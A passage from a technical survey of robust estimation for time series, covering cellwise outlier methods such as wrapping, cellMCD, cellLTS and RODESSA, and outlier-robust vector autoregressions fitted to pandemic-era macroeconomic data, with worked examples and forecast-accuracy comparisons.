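The simplest of the robust covariance estimators is wrapping, which Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data*, designed for tables with thousands of columns. The program standardises each column with a robust location and scale, transforms every standardised value z, and computes ordinary correlations from the results. The transformation is

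ψ(z) = z if |z| ≤ b

ψ(z) = q_1 tanh(q_2(c − |z|)) sign(z) if b < |z| ≤ c

ψ(z) = 0 if |z| > c

The Python package described in *RobPy* (2024) uses b = 1.5 and c = 4 by default, which makes q_1 about 1.54 and q_2 about 0.86. Values within 1.5 standard deviations of the centre, 87% of a normal sample, are unchanged. A standardised value of 3 becomes 1.07, and anything beyond 4 becomes zero.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw show that, for uncorrelated normal data, the efficiency of such a correlation is the square of the efficiency of the M-estimator of location with the same ψ. For wrapping, the efficiency is 0.94², or about 89%. The breakdown point, defined here as the smallest share of contamination that can reduce the correlation of two identical variables to zero, is 25%.

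Suppose a series has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8 and very large, isolated errors in 5% of periods. The ordinary sample autocorrelation falls almost to zero, while the estimate from the wrapped series is about 0.74. On clean data the wrapped estimate is 0.78, because wrapping introduces a small bias. Robust autocorrelations estimated separately for each lag may not be ones that any stationary series could have. Wrapping the whole series once and then computing autocovariances in the usual way, dividing each sum by n, always gives autocorrelations that a stationary series could have.

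On a dataset with 1,000 rows and 500 columns, the method took 0.28 seconds on a laptop, compared with 0.17 seconds for ordinary correlations and almost 27 minutes for a leading row-based method.

Wrapping has the weakness that it transforms each value without using the neighbouring ones. In an AR(1) with φ = 0.95, the standard deviation of the series is 3.2 times that of the innovations, so a recording error of four innovation standard deviations shifts a value by only 1.25 standard deviations of the series. If the correct value was near the mean, wrapping leaves the erroneous one unchanged, although it stands out clearly from the months on either side.

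### The cellwise minimum covariance determinant

The row-based method in that comparison was the minimum covariance determinant, which finds the h rows whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023), in *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator*, adapt it to select cells instead of rows. Their method, cellMCD, chooses a mean vector μ, a covariance matrix Σ and a set of flagged cells that together minimise

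Σ_i [ln|Σ_i| + d_i ln(2π) + (x_i − μ_i)′ Σ_i^(−1) (x_i − μ_i)] + Σ_j q_j m_j

Here x_i contains the d_i unflagged cells of row i, and μ_i and Σ_i are the matching parts of μ and Σ. The first sum is minus twice the Gaussian log likelihood of the unflagged cells. Minimising it alone would usually flag too many cells, so the second sum adds a penalty q_j for each of the m_j flagged cells in column j.

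Each column must keep at least h unflagged cells, where h is by default 75% of the column's cells. With a much lower h, two columns might have no row in which both cells are unflagged, and the method could not estimate their covariance. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ must also stay above a small positive number, so that Σ has an inverse.

The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold μ and Σ fixed. Going through the columns in turn, predict each cell from the unflagged cells in its row, and flag it if that lowers the objective. If this would leave a column with fewer than h unflagged cells, keep the h cells that fit best.
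2. Hold the flags fixed and treat the flagged cells as missing. Update μ and Σ with one step of the EM algorithm, the standard method for incomplete data.

Neither step can raise the objective, so the algorithm always converges, though possibly to a local minimum. The penalty is q_j = 6.63 + ln(2π) + ln C_j, where C_j is an initial estimate of the variance of column j given the other columns. With this choice, the method flags a cell when its value is more than about 2.6 conditional standard deviations from its prediction, which happens to about 1% of clean normal cells.

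The earlier eight-period series with the additive outlier can be arranged in a table with columns for y_t, y_{t−1} and y_{t−2}. In one row, the outlying 8 is in the middle column, between 1 and −1. With the true parameters, the prediction for this cell from the other two values is 0 and the conditional standard deviation is 0.89, so the 8 lies 8.9 standard deviations from its prediction. This distance equals Chen and Liu's statistic for an additive outlier. Their procedure starts from a least-squares fit, whereas cellMCD starts from a robust fit that combines wrapping with predictions of each column from the others.

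Raymaekers and Rousseeuw tested cellMCD on tables of 10 to 40 columns with 10% or 20% bad cells, many of them unusual only in combination with other cells. CellMCD and a predecessor estimated the covariance matrix best overall. On clean data, cellMCD had an efficiency of 89% to 96%, while the row-based version with the same h had an efficiency below 70%.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw require at least five rows per column. An AR(12) would need 65 rows, which is easy to meet, but a five-variable VAR(12) would need 325, or 27 years of monthly data.

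### Cellwise trimmed squares

Computing regression coefficients from a robust covariance matrix works best when all the clean data are close to normal. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Least Trimmed Squares Regression with Missing Values and Cellwise Outliers*, propose a method that relies less on normality, called cellLTS:

1. Estimate the covariance matrix of the regressors with cellMCD, without using the response.
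2. Flag the bad cells among the regressors, and replace each flagged or missing cell with its best linear prediction from the other cells in the row.
3. Regress the response on the cleaned regressors by least trimmed squares, with a tiny penalty on the squared coefficients in case some regressors are nearly collinear.

The first and third steps use differences between pairs of rows because these differences have symmetric distributions even when the data are skewed. The intercept cancels out of the differences, so the program estimates it afterwards. A table of 400 rows has 79,800 pairs, but using about 8,000 random pairs gave almost the same accuracy as using them all.

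This division of labour suits an autoregression. If the second step catches every bad regressor, only rows with a bad response remain bad. In the AR(12) with 5% bad months, that reduces the share of bad rows from 49% to 5%, and trimmed squares can easily handle 5%.

Unlike earlier cellwise regression methods, CellLTS also cleans the regressors before making a prediction. In forecasting, it checks the values at the forecast origin. Suppose a series ends 1, 2, 1, 8, and the model uses two lags. With the true parameters, the usual forecast is 4. CellLTS would flag the 8, replace it with 0.5, and forecast 0.25. If the 8 was a recording error, the next value is −1, and the forecast error falls from 5 to 1.25. If it was a genuine shock, the next value is 3, and the error rises from 1 to 2.75. The method assumes that an extreme regressor is wrong, but at the end of a series the forecaster cannot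 confirm this from the data.

The breakdown point of cellLTS, measured as the share of bad cells in a column, is (n − h + 1)/n, where n is the number of rows. It is about 25% with the usual h of 0.75n, and a smaller h can raise it to about 50%. According to Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, this is the first breakdown result for a cellwise regression method.

Most regression estimators cannot do nearly as well. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) gives an upper limit of about 1/(p + 1), or 7.7% with twelve regressors, for every estimator with two common properties. The first is that multiplying the response by a constant multiplies the coefficients by the same constant. The second is that adding a multiple of a regressor to the response raises that regressor's coefficient by that multiple. CellLTS lacks the second property because it regresses on cleaned values instead of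 the recorded ones.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw compared cellLTS with least squares and three earlier cellwise methods on tables with 100 rows and 10 regressors and tables with 400 rows and 20 regressors. They replaced 10% or 20% of the cells in every column, including the response, with a fixed value between 1 and 10. The coefficient errors of least squares and two of the cellwise methods kept growing as this value increased. The third method's errors were more stable but large. The errors of cellLTS rose while the bad cells were hard to tell from good ones, then fell.

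The third method made the worst predictions when the new rows also contained bad cells, while cellLTS still predicted well. The simulated rows were independent, so the results do not directly measure performance in autoregressions.

In a regression of cancer death rates across 3,047 US counties, some recorded median ages exceeded 400 years. The coefficient on median age was −0.01 with least squares and −0.73 with cellLTS. After the researchers removed the impossible ages by hand, least squares gave −0.61.

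### Cellwise methods with lagged data

In *Challenges of cellwise outliers*, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw simulated 1,000 values from an AR(3) model and replaced every seventh value with 10, which put a bad cell in 57% of the rows. In a 2026 comment in the same journal issue, Agostinelli repeated the simulation with 4 instead of 10. The table combines the two simulations. The two-step S-estimator first filters out suspicious cells, then estimates the covariance matrix with a robust method that allows for missing values.

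| Bad value | Estimator | φ_1 | φ_2 | φ_3 | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | True values | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | Least squares | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 3.79 |
| 10 | Trimmed squares | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 10 | MM-estimator | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 1.72 |
| 10 | Two-step S-estimator | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 10 | CellMCD | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| 4 | Two-step S-estimator | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.84 |
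| 4 | CellMCD | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| 4 | Series filtered first, S-estimator | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| 4 | Series filtered first, affected rows dropped | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

The smaller outliers are harder to find. This series has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so a value of 10 is more than five standard deviations from the mean, while a value of 4 is only about two. The two-step estimator's default filter flagged none of the 4s, but CellMCD did only slightly worse than before.

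Agostinelli proposes treating time-series outliers as cellwise outliers, but filtering the series once, before building the table of lags. An observation flagged in the series is then treated as missing in every row that contains it. The best filter flagged all 143 bad values and 57 of the 857 good ones, while another flagged only 98 of the bad values.

Dropping every row with a flagged value, which resembles Yang and Sandberg's correction, worked almost as well, although it left only about a third of the rows. Each line of the table comes from a single simulated series, so small differences between the methods mean little. The bad values were also identical and evenly spaced, unlike most real errors.

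Models with moving-average terms are harder. Agostinelli considers a common procedure that fits a long autoregression, computes its residuals, and then regresses the series on its own lags and the lagged residuals. If the long autoregression has ten lags, each additive outlier can disturb eleven residuals. If 5% of the observations are outliers, up to 43% of the cells in each residual column would be affected, well above cellMCD's default limit of 25%. Agostinelli warns that outliers spreading in this way can cause most modern cellwise methods to fail.

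Raymaekers and Rousseeuw do not seem to have published a rejoinder. The time-series entry in the 2026 review by Hubert and colleagues lists only the AR(3) example and the method Rousseeuw developed with others.

The breakdown results carry over to lagged data because they apply to any fixed table that meets a geometric condition, whether or not its rows are independent. If 10% of months are bad, about 10% of the cells in each column are bad, however many lags the model has. But the breakdown results guarantee only that the estimates stay bounded, not that they are accurate.

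The consistency proof for cellMCD and the efficiency figures assume independent rows, but neighbouring rows in a table of lags share all but one of their observations. Neither method comes with a consistency proof or a formula for standard errors when rows overlap in this way.

The methods also do not account for the same observation recurring in several rows, so they can flag it in one row and keep it in another. For example, in a three-column table built from an AR(1) with φ = 0.8 and an innovation standard deviation of 1, a value that should be 0, like its neighbours, might have an error of 2.2. In the middle column, where the method can use the values on both sides, the error is 2.8 conditional standard deviations, and cellMCD flags it. In the two outer columns it is only 2.2, so cellMCD keeps the bad value in two of its three rows.

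Innovation outliers pose a different problem, because the cellwise model treats every flagged value as an error. In the short series with the innovation outlier, the value 8 lies 7.2 conditional standard deviations from its prediction in the middle column. CellMCD would flag it there and lose the informative step from 8 to 3. With heavy-tailed innovations, it would lose such steps repeatedly.

### RODESSA

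RODESSA is the only one of these methods designed for time series from the start. Centofanti, Hubert and colleagues (2023), including Rousseeuw, present it in *Multivariate Singular Spectrum Analysis by Robust Diagonalwise Low-Rank Approximation*. RODESSA is a robust version of singular spectrum analysis, which separates trends and cycles from noise without fitting an ARMA model.

Singular spectrum analysis slides a window of length L along the series and makes each stretch of L values a column of a matrix. For several series, it places their matrices side by side. A series made up of a few trends and cycles gives a matrix of low rank, so the method finds the closest matrix of rank q, the number of components the forecaster chooses to keep. It then averages the entries that belong to the same date to get a smoothed series. Each forecast is a weighted sum of the last L − 1 smoothed values.

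The usual way to find the low-rank matrix is a least-squares fit, which outliers can distort. Each observation fills a diagonal of the matrix. With 70 observations and a window of 35, a single bad value in the middle of the series appears in all 35 rows, so discarding the affected rows would leave no data.

RODESSA therefore judges whole diagonals:

1. For each observation, it averages the squared residuals along the diagonal and applies a bounded loss (Tukey's bisquare) to the result. This limits the effect of a bad value in one series.
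2. For each date, it averages these losses over all the series and applies a second bounded loss. This limits the effect of dates on which several series are unusual together.
3. It turns the two losses into weights, refits the low-rank matrix by weighted least squares, and repeats until the fit settles.

Centofanti and colleagues tested RODESSA on four series of 70 observations, each a cycle of ten periods plus noise, and forecast the next 20 periods. They added outliers of up to eight noise standard deviations to 10% or 20% of the values, either in individual values or in all four series at once. On clean data, RODESSA was almost as accurate as the classical method. With outliers, the classical method's forecast errors kept growing with the size of the outliers, while RODESSA's stayed small. RODESSA also did better than three earlier robust versions, especially when the outliers hit all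 four series on the same dates.

They also applied RODESSA to the temperatures in six coaches of a passenger train, recorded about every four minutes from 10:00 to 22:00. It flagged several periods when all six coaches were unusually warm. These were stops at terminal stations with the doors open. At one time point shortly after 16:00, no single temperature looked unusual, but all six were rather low, and RODESSA flagged the time point as a whole. Its forecasts 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead had smaller median errors overall than those of the other methods.

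Both tests suit a model of regular cycles plus noise. In the simulations, a shock affected only its own period, as an additive outlier does. In many economic series, however, shocks carry over into later periods, and RODESSA could smooth away a genuine shock that the forecast should take into account.

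## Vector autoregressions that withstand extreme shocks

US payroll employment fell by about 15% from March to April 2020, nearly sixteen times the previous record fall for one month. As government relief payments arrived, real personal income rose by about 12% that same month, three times its previous record. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) report both figures in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* and show how such months affect a VAR.

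By a rough calculation, April 2020 adds about 225 squared percentage points to the sum of squares for payroll growth. The other 783 months from March 1959 to June 2024 would together add only 196, even if growth in each had been half a point from its mean, which is much more than usual. In a least-squares regression on the previous month's payroll growth, the single step from April to May 2020 therefore has more than half of the total weight.

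Carriero and colleagues fitted a VAR with constant error variance to 16 monthly US series, using data up to April 2020. The model's median forecast for payroll growth in May was an annual rate of −136%, or a further fall of about 11% in one month, and its forecasts for the next few months were between −64% and −124%. Payrolls rose in May. Two VARs that let the error variance change over time forecast −18% and −20% for May, which was still the wrong direction but much less extreme.

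Álvarez and Odendahl (2022) found the same problem in the euro area. In *Data Outliers and Bayesian VARs in the Euro Area*, they fitted a VAR to ten quarterly series from 1985, once with data to the end of 2019 and once with data to the third quarter of 2021. The seven extra quarters considerably changed the model's forecast paths for GDP and inflation, as well as its error variances for GDP, wages, employment and foreign demand.

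Both studies use Bayesian VARs, which combine the data with a prior distribution that pulls the coefficients towards simple values. The prior keeps a model with many coefficients from fitting noise, but it did not prevent this distortion.

### Dropping the months or rescaling them

The treatments differ mainly in their assumptions about u_t, the error vector of the VAR. In an ordinary VAR, u_t = e_t, where e_t is normal with a constant covariance matrix.

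Schorfheide and Song (2024), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, leave several pandemic months out of the estimation. This is the same as assuming

u_t = e_t + v_t

where v_t can take any value in the dropped months and is zero in all others. A free v_t acts as a dummy variable for its month.

Ending the estimation sample in February 2020 removes the problem completely. In a longer sample, if the model has twelve lags, Yang and Sandberg's correction would also require dropping the twelve months after the shock, unless the economy recovered from it in its usual way.

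Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, accept dropping the months for estimating coefficients but not for forecasting, because it understates uncertainty. They keep the months and rescale their errors:

u_t = s_t e_t

The factor s_t is 1 until February 2020. March, April and May 2020 each have their own factor, and after May the factor returns towards 1 at a constant rate ρ:

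s_{May+j} = 1 + (s_May − 1)ρ^j

The model estimates these factors and ρ along with the coefficients. A month with s_t = 20 has 1/400 of the usual weight in the estimation.

Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2021), in the working-paper version of their study, give a formula that shows how this works. Take an AR(1) without an intercept, a prior for φ with mean φ_0 and variance ω², and one observation whose error has variance σ_t². The estimate is

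φ̂ = (1 − κ)φ_0 + κ y_t / y_{t−1}

κ = ω² / (ω² + σ_t² / y_{t−1}²)

so κ is the weight on the data. Let ω = 0.2. In an ordinary month, with y_{t−1} = 1 and σ_t = 1, κ is about 4%. If σ_t jumps to 20, κ falls to 0.01%. But in the next month the extreme value is the regressor, so y_{t−1} is about 20. If σ_t has already returned to 1, κ is 94%, and this one observation almost completely determines the estimate. If σ_t is still 20, κ is 4% again. Rescaling therefore protects the coefficients only if the variance stays high while the extreme values are still regressors, which is an argument for letting s_t decline gradually.

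### Volatility that can jump

The Lenza–Primiceri model is made for one event with a known date. Stochastic volatility is a more general approach, which forecasters used before the pandemic because it often made forecasts more accurate. The error is

u_t = L D_t ε_t

where ε_t is a vector of independent standard normal shocks. D_t is a diagonal matrix of standard deviations, and the lower triangular matrix L passes each shock on to the series listed after it. The logarithms of the variances follow random walks, so the model treats every change in volatility as permanent.

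That assumption fits a brief, enormous shock poorly. Carriero and colleagues' estimate of payroll volatility was below 10 in early 2020, rose to almost 60 in April and was still around 20 in September. At each date the model's forecasts kept volatility at its current level, which made the forecast intervals extremely wide. Because a random walk cannot easily jump, the pandemic quarters in Álvarez and Odendahl's euro-area data even raised the estimated volatility of GDP, wages and employment in the early 1990s and around the 2008 financial crisis.

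Carriero and colleagues therefore add temporary jumps:

u_t = L D_t O_t ε_t

Each diagonal element of O_t is normally 1. With a small probability, which the model estimates for each series, it is instead a random number between 2 and 20. They call this model SVO. Their preferred version, SVO-t, adds another diagonal matrix:

u_t = L D_t O_t Q_t ε_t

The elements of Q_t vary so that the elements of Q_t ε_t follow Student t distributions. O_t then handles rare, large outliers, while Q_t handles smaller, more frequent ones. For about half of the 16 series, the estimated t distribution has 3 degrees of freedom and so heavy tails. For six others, it has more than 20 and is nearly normal.

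With SVO-t, payroll volatility jumped to about 90 in April 2020, but its permanent part peaked at about 12. The model treated the rest as temporary, so its forecast intervals were much narrower than those of the plain stochastic-volatility model.

None of these error equations changes the forecast origin, so an extreme last value still affects the forecasts in full. Carriero and colleagues also tried treating every value more than five interquartile ranges from its series' median as missing, both in estimation and at the forecast origin. The model then fills in these values from the rest of the data. This gave sensible point forecasts but intervals that were too narrow, because the model discarded past outliers and made no allowance for new ones. From March 2020 to February 2021, its total log probability for the one-month-ahead outcomes was about 950 lower than that of plain stochastic volatility.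 SVO had the best score, followed by SVO-t.

The choice matters less in calmer times. For forecasts made from 1975 to 2017, SVO-t and plain stochastic volatility had almost the same root mean squared errors. On a score for the whole forecast distribution, SVO-t did better by 2–6% at 12 months and by up to 15% at 24 months. But the working paper reports that a VAR with constant variance often beat plain stochastic volatility by 20–25% on the same score at 24 months. Much of SVO-t's long-range gain may therefore come from correcting a weakness of stochastic volatility that the constant-variance VAR does not have.

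### Splitting each error in two

The remaining approach is robust estimation. The trimmed-squares VAR of Croux and Joossens drops whole months, and Muler and Yohai's VAR stops a bad month from disturbing later residuals. *Macroeconomic forecasting with outlier-robust VAR* (Kim, 2025) uses Huber's loss instead but arrives at it from a different starting point. A revised version is a chapter of the dissertation *Essays on Robust Time Series Estimation and Forecasting* (Kim, 2026).

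Kim splits the error of each series into a regular part and an outlier part, u_t = e_t + v_t. This is the same equation as for dropped months, but now every month has an outlier part, and using it carries a penalty. For each series, the estimator picks the coefficients and the outlier parts that minimise

½ Σ (u_t − v_t)² + λ Σ |v_t|

For given coefficients we know the residuals u_t, so we can solve for each v_t separately. Moving v_t away from zero reduces the squared term at a rate of |u_t| at first and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. It is worthwhile only if |u_t| is larger than λ, and only until the regular part has shrunk to λ. The solution is

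v_t = 0 if |u_t| ≤ λ

v_t = sign(u_t)(|u_t| − λ) if |u_t| > λ

Putting this back into the objective gives each month's loss:

u_t²/2 if |u_t| ≤ λ

λ²/2 + λ(|u_t| − λ) = λ|u_t| − λ²/2 if |u_t| > λ

This is Huber's loss with cut-off λ, so the coefficients are Huber M-estimates, which reweighted least squares can compute one equation at a time. The method also estimates each outlier. In the earlier eight-period series with the innovation outlier, Huber's fit left a residual of 7.5 with a cut-off of 1.8, so the regular part is 1.8 and the estimated outlier is 5.7.

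Kim sets each series' cut-off at 3 to 5 times the interquartile range of its least-squares residuals, choosing the multiple by cross-validation. For normal errors this is 4 to 6.7 standard deviations, compared with the usual 1.345. The estimator is therefore almost identical to least squares on clean normal data and loses practically no efficiency. But an outlier can influence the coefficients three to five times as much as with the usual cut-off.

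The table compares this pull, the derivative of the loss at a large positive residual u, across the treatments for one series whose regular errors have a standard deviation of 1. For the free scale factor, the best-fitting s_t is u, so the loss grows only with the logarithm of u.

| Treatment | Loss | Pull | Pull at u = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAR | u²/2 | u | 20 |
| Penalised outlier part, λ = 4 | λu − λ²/2 | λ | 4 |
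| Student t errors, 3 degrees of freedom | 2 log(1 + u²/3) | about 4/u | 0.2 |
| Free scale factor for the month | log u + 1/2 | 1/u | 0.05 |
| Month dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure Kim's estimator is the least robust of the alternatives to an ordinary VAR, because a large shock never loses its influence.

Like plain M-estimators, these methods do not limit leverage directly. Kim's model covers only innovation outliers and explicitly excludes additive ones. Even with innovation outliers, the months after a shock should get full weight only if the economy recovers in its usual way, and Davis and Ng's results for 2020 suggest that it did not.

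Kim proves that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples. The proof assumes independent errors with a constant distribution and finite variance, which rules out changing volatility. It also assumes that each month's leverage becomes negligible as the sample grows, but the payroll figure for April 2020 has large leverage in Kim's sample.

The method has an advantage over dropping whole months because it can downweight a month in one equation and keep it in another. In the dissertation's full-sample fit, each series has four to six outliers in 772 months. March and April 2020 are outliers for every series except inflation, whose outliers are August 1973, September 2005, October and November 2008, and July 2022. These counts depend on how the cut-offs are chosen. The 2025 version used a different kind of cross-validation to choose them and listed ten payroll outliers instead of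 four.

### How well the robust VAR forecast after the pandemic

Kim tested the method on five monthly US series: industrial production, real consumption, the unemployment rate, payrolls and consumer prices. All except unemployment are in monthly growth rates. The data run from March 1959 to June 2024, and the models have twelve lags. Kim made forecasts in each of the 40 months from March 2020 to June 2023, re-estimating the models every time.

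The table shows the robust VAR's forecast errors divided by those of a standard VAR, so values below 1 mean the robust VAR was more accurate. RMS is the root mean squared error, MAE is the mean absolute error, and the numbers in the headings are forecast horizons in months.

| Series | RMS, 1 | RMS, 4 | RMS, 8 | RMS, 12 | MAE, 1 | MAE, 4 | MAE, 8 | MAE, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
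| Consumption | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Unemployment | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Payrolls | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| Inflation | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The clearest gain is for payrolls four months ahead, where the mean absolute error fell from 0.33 to 0.20 percentage points. Unemployment forecasts also improved at twelve months. Otherwise the differences are small, with 17 of the 20 RMS ratios between 0.96 and 1.03. The mean absolute error was lower in 13 of 20 cases, equal in four and higher in three.

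The 2025 abstract describes the robust forecasts as "generally more accurate" than those of the standard VAR and SVO. The dissertation's abstract omits "generally", although the table's figures are the same in both versions. The table shows only that the robust VAR was much better for payrolls at some horizons, better for unemployment a year ahead, and about equal elsewhere. Kim reports no significance tests for these ratios, and 40 overlapping forecasts from one unusual period are not much evidence.

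The one-month RMS error for payrolls could hardly have been lower, because no coefficient estimates from earlier data could have predicted the lockdowns. A miss of about 15 points for April 2020 alone produces an RMS error of about 2.4 over 40 forecasts, and the two models' actual values were 2.43 and 2.42.

Both models forecast unemployment poorly. One month ahead, the standard VAR was off by 1.85 percentage points on average and the robust VAR by 1.84. According to the published unemployment figures, a forecaster who always predicted no change would have been off by only about 0.6. The ratio of 1.00 therefore means that the robust VAR only matched a very poor benchmark. A likely cause is that, for months after April 2020, both models started from extreme recent values and multiplied them by coefficients that either described ordinary months or had been distorted by those same values.

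Kim's forecasts from data up to April 2020 show both the benefit and the limit of robust estimation. The April figures enter the estimation only as responses, which is where Huber's loss works best. The standard VAR predicted a negative unemployment rate for 2022, while the robust VAR's forecasts were much steadier and mostly closer to the outcomes. But it also predicted that inflation would swing from −2% to 2% between September 2020 and January 2021.

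In the dissertation, Kim chose the cut-offs for the full-sample fit by how well they forecast from January 2000 to June 2024, which includes the whole test period. If the forecasting test used the same cut-offs, the robust VAR had some advantage from being tuned on the data used to test it.

### Why the stochastic-volatility model did so badly

Kim also tested SVO, which forecast very poorly at longer horizons. Its RMS error for unemployment was 1.72 times that of the standard VAR at four months, 3.88 times at eight and 5.58 times at twelve. For payrolls, the ratio was about 2.4 at all three horizons. SVO did well only one month ahead, and mainly for unemployment, where its mean absolute error was 0.72 points, less than half that of either of the other models.

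A few very large errors explain much of this. SVO's twelve-month-ahead unemployment forecasts had an RMS error of 4.65 points and a mean absolute error of 2.02, which is possible only if at least one error exceeded ten points. The SVO forecasts that Kim made in April 2020 followed the outcomes closely, so the largest errors must have come from forecasts made on other dates.

These results do not fit well with those of Carriero and colleagues. In their forecasts for 1975 to 2017, the root mean squared errors of SVO and SVO-t differed by 4% at most, and those of plain stochastic volatility and constant variance by about 3%. The periods differ, however, and they had too few pandemic forecasts to compare average accuracy. They also recommend SVO-t, which Kim did not include in this test, although the April 2020 forecasts of SVO and SVO-t were almost identical. Kim adapted their program to five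 series instead of 16 and used monthly growth rates instead of annualised ones, so settings that suit their data may not suit Kim's.

The number of series matters. When Kim repeated the test with the original 16 series, SVO had a smaller mean absolute error than the robust VAR in 35 of 64 comparisons. The table shows some of these comparisons, again relative to a standard VAR.

| Series | Robust, 1 month | Robust, 12 months | SVO, 1 month | SVO, 12 months |
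|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payrolls | 0.76 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Unemployment | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Housing starts | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Consumer prices | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

Kim's main text concludes that SVO improves forecasts of financial variables but not necessarily of macroeconomic ones. This fits poorly with the results for payrolls, unemployment and housing starts. The appendix offers a better explanation. With 16 series and twelve lags, each equation has 193 coefficients. SVO's prior shrinks them, while the robust VAR estimates them without shrinkage and fits noise. Huber's loss protects against outliers but does not reduce the number of coefficients, so a robust VAR of this size also needs a prior or a penalty on the coefficients.

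### Preset dates or estimated ones

Should the model look for outliers in every period, or only in those that the forecaster has marked in advance? Álvarez and Odendahl compared models on this point with their euro-area data. Their error equation is

u_t = o_t S_t L D_t ε_t

The number o_t scales the errors of all series together, and the diagonal matrix S_t scales each series separately. Like the elements of O_t in SVO, these factors are usually 1 and occasionally between 2 and 20. However, O_t scales the shocks before L spreads them across the series, while o_t and S_t scale the final errors. Scaling the final errors leaves their correlations unchanged and also works with a constant covariance matrix in place of L D_t.

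With constant volatility, the outlier factors limited the influence of the pandemic data. The estimated variances stayed close to those from data ending in 2019, and the forecast paths changed much less than without the factors. The factors worked less well with stochastic volatility, and the pandemic data still changed the estimated volatility of GDP around 2008.

Álvarez and Odendahl then tested whether searching for outliers would have improved forecasts for 2002 to 2019, before the pandemic. In the constant-volatility model, the search reduced the mean squared error for GDP by 11% one quarter ahead and for employment by 7% eight quarters ahead, but raised it for inflation by 14% eight quarters ahead. In the stochastic-volatility model, the search made little difference to most point forecasts.

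With constant volatility, the score for the whole forecast distribution eight quarters ahead worsened by 42% for the exchange rate and 30% for wages. The largest deterioration was 15% with stochastic volatility and 19% with SVO. Álvarez and Odendahl therefore recommend allowing for outliers only on preset dates around the start of the pandemic.

A likely reason is that a model that allows for outliers in past data also assigns some probability to future ones. If an outlier multiplies the error's standard deviation by a factor distributed uniformly between 2 and 20, the mean square of that factor is 148. If outliers occur in 1% of periods, the average error variance is about 2.5 times the ordinary one. The probability of at least one outlier rises with the number of periods the forecast covers.

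This finding is partly consistent with the US results. Carriero and colleagues also found that SVO's forecast distributions were worse than SVO-t's at long horizons, by as much as 10–12% for some series, which is why they preferred SVO-t. Álvarez and Odendahl did not test SVO-t, so their results are evidence against rare, very large outlier factors but not necessarily against Student t errors.

Preset dates also have the drawback that nobody can set them before the shock. A forecaster who followed this advice in February 2020 would have had an ordinary VAR when the April figures arrived. Carriero and colleagues tried a similar approach with a dummy variable for every month from March 2020. Its point forecasts were similar to those of their outlier models, but its intervals were much narrower because the dummies build in the assumption that the pandemic months were exceptional. Preset dates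 are therefore a reasonable way to estimate coefficients after a known event, but the intervals need some other allowance for the next shock.

### Truncation in large VARs

A VAR with 16 series and twelve lags has 3,072 lag coefficients, and some applications have hundreds of series. Wang and Tsay (2023), in *Rate-optimal robust estimation of high-dimensional vector autoregressive models*, combine robustness with a restriction on the coefficients. They first truncate the data, moving values beyond a threshold back to it, and estimate the autocovariances from the truncated series. They then look for simple coefficient matrices that nearly satisfy the Yule–Walker equations. "Simple" can mean that most coefficients are zero, a few common factors drive all the series, or each series depends only on its neighbours in a list or network.

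Unlike Kim's method, truncation limits leverage, because it changes the regressors as well as the responses. In the earlier eight-period series with the additive outlier, truncating at 4 raises the least-squares estimate from 0.06 to 0.17, closer to the true value of 0.5. With the innovation outlier, truncating at 4 makes the estimate worse, raising it from 0.54 to 0.79. The original series falls from 8 to 3, but the truncated series falls only from 4 to 3, so shocks appear to last longer than they do.

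Wang and Tsay let the threshold rise with the sample size, so this bias disappears in the limit. If the data have finite fourth moments, their estimates converge as fast as they would with light-tailed data. Convergence is slower when the tails are heavier, as they are for daily share returns with a tail index of about 3.3.

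## What robust estimation does to forecast accuracy

Robust methods can improve forecasts by estimating the coefficients better, cleaning the value at the forecast origin, or producing more realistic forecast intervals. Most of the estimators described so far do only the first, and better coefficients alone can make forecasts worse.

### Good coefficients and a bad last value

In the earlier example of an AR(1) with φ = 0.8 and variance 1, 5% of the recorded values carry errors with variance 20. Least squares gives a coefficient of 0.4, which makes forecasts from a clean last value less accurate, as shown earlier. But one forecast in twenty starts from a bad value. An error of size ω at the forecast origin shifts the forecast by φ̂ω, so the correct coefficient of 0.8 passes on twice as much of the error as the biased 0.4. The table shows mean squared errors for the next clean value.

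| | Clean origin | Bad origin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares coefficient, 0.4 | 0.52 | 3.72 | 0.68 |
| Exact coefficient, 0.8 | 0.36 | 13.16 | 1.00 |
| Exact coefficient, bad origin replaced | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

On average, the exact coefficient does worse than the biased one and no better than always forecasting the mean. This is because least squares finds the coefficient that predicts best from values with as many errors as those in the sample. A forecaster who doesn't clean the forecast origin needs that coefficient, at least for squared error. The exact coefficient still gives the better forecast in the 95% of periods with a clean origin.

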